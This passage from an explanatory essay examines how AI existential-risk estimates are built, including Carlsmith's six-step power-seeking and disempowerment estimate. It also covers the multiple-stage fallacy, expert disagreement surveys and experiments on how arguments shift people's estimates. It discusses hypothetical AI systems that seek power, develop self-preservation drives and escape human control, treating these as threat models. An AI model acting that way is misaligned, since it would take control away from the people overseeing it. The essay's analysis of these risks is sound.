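Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%.

The first five steps are predictions about AI and how people will respond to it. If all five come true, machines have taken power permanently. The sixth step, put at 95%, is a judgment about whether that outcome counts as an existential catastrophe, not a prediction of a further event. It depends on how good a future without human control could be.

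People who agree completely about the first five steps could still get different totals by changing the last factor. Someone who defines permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe would replace the 95% with 100% and get 5.4%. Someone who thinks machines might well create a future as good as ours might use 50% and get 2.7%. For extinction alone, the last factor has to be the chance that everyone dies, and Greenblatt's 25% would give about 1.4%.

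In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities of the individual steps can double their product. Raising the two 65% steps to 75%, the two 40% steps to 46% and the 80% step to 92% gives 10.4%. Few people could explain why they believe 46% rather than 40%, so the inputs are too imprecise to distinguish 5% from 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that estimates built this way tend to be too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so a long enough list of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2% (0.5⁶), but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has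 survived five stages has shown unusual strength, so 50% was probably too low for the sixth.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Carlsmith set his steps up this way, but it is hard to do in practice. For example, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would suggest people were bad at controlling them, which is a reason to raise the 40% for the fifth step. But the damage would also frighten governments into acting, which is a reason to lower it.

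The six steps also cover only one route, so the total for all routes must be higher. But a list of steps can also make the estimate too high, if each step sounds plausible mainly because it continues a good story.

### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited, whose beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Experts in the second cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself, much as the species argument assumes.

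The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Overall, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Field reasonably infers that explaining such concepts would improve the debate, but the survey can't show that knowledge causes concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship program. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had barely thought about these questions gave the same median estimate as the rest.

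Even the tool camp did not wholly dismiss the risks. More than three-quarters of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% said that people generally overstate those risks. A person can hold both views, since an exaggerated danger can still deserve attention.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI, and compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides disagreed mostly about predictions and about cause and effect, and seldom about current facts or values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

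If that is right, new evidence could in principle narrow the gap, which it couldn't do if the guests disagreed about values. But podcast guests are an unusual sample, and speakers often don't define their terms. The language models had to infer about 40% of the premises about definitions because nobody had stated them. Two guests who define "catastrophe" differently could easily seem to disagree about a forecast.

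### Whether arguments change people's estimates

Grace and Nathan Young ran an informal experiment on how arguments about AI risk affect the American public's estimates of that risk. About 500 people took part in the main round. Each estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, and then estimated it again. The arguments matched those in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, with an added control argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

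The species argument raised estimates moderately, but less than arguments about people misusing the power AI gives them, about AI speeding up the invention of dangerous tools, and about events moving too fast for human control. The argument from expert opinion did worst. One likely reason is that it included expert estimates of 0.4% to 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%, so a typical participant who trusted the experts would have lowered their estimate.

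None of the arguments changed people's estimates much. 20% of responses were increases, 15% were decreases and 65% were unchanged, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Only about 45 people read each argument, so at those rates about nine would have raised their estimates and seven would have lowered them. A few different answers could have changed the ranking. Participants also rated the music argument the third most compelling, though it gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. One person rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

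Listing counterarguments made a much clearer difference. In the first round, Grace and Young printed objections below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. In AI Impacts' list, one objection to the species argument is that powerful countries don't usually wipe out weaker ones and that most colonized countries eventually gained independence. When Grace and Young removed the objections, estimates rose slightly overall. The rounds were small and separate, so other differences may have contributed, but the result suggests that the text printed beside a survey question can raise or lower people's estimates.

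Answers shifted more among a live audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put counterarguments to him. Before and after the event, they asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question in which each answer was a range of probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median among the 89 people who answered both times rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

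Although the median appears to jump 20 points, 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answers, and the mean rose by only about 6 points. The ranges were so wide that a few people crossing a boundary could shift the median a long way. The audience's starting point of around 50% isn't comparable with the researchers' 5%, because these people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and Kestin and Soares had told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

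Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and the rest made no increase. The experts had presumably heard most of the arguments already, so the size of the change may depend more on how new an argument is to its audience than on how good it is.
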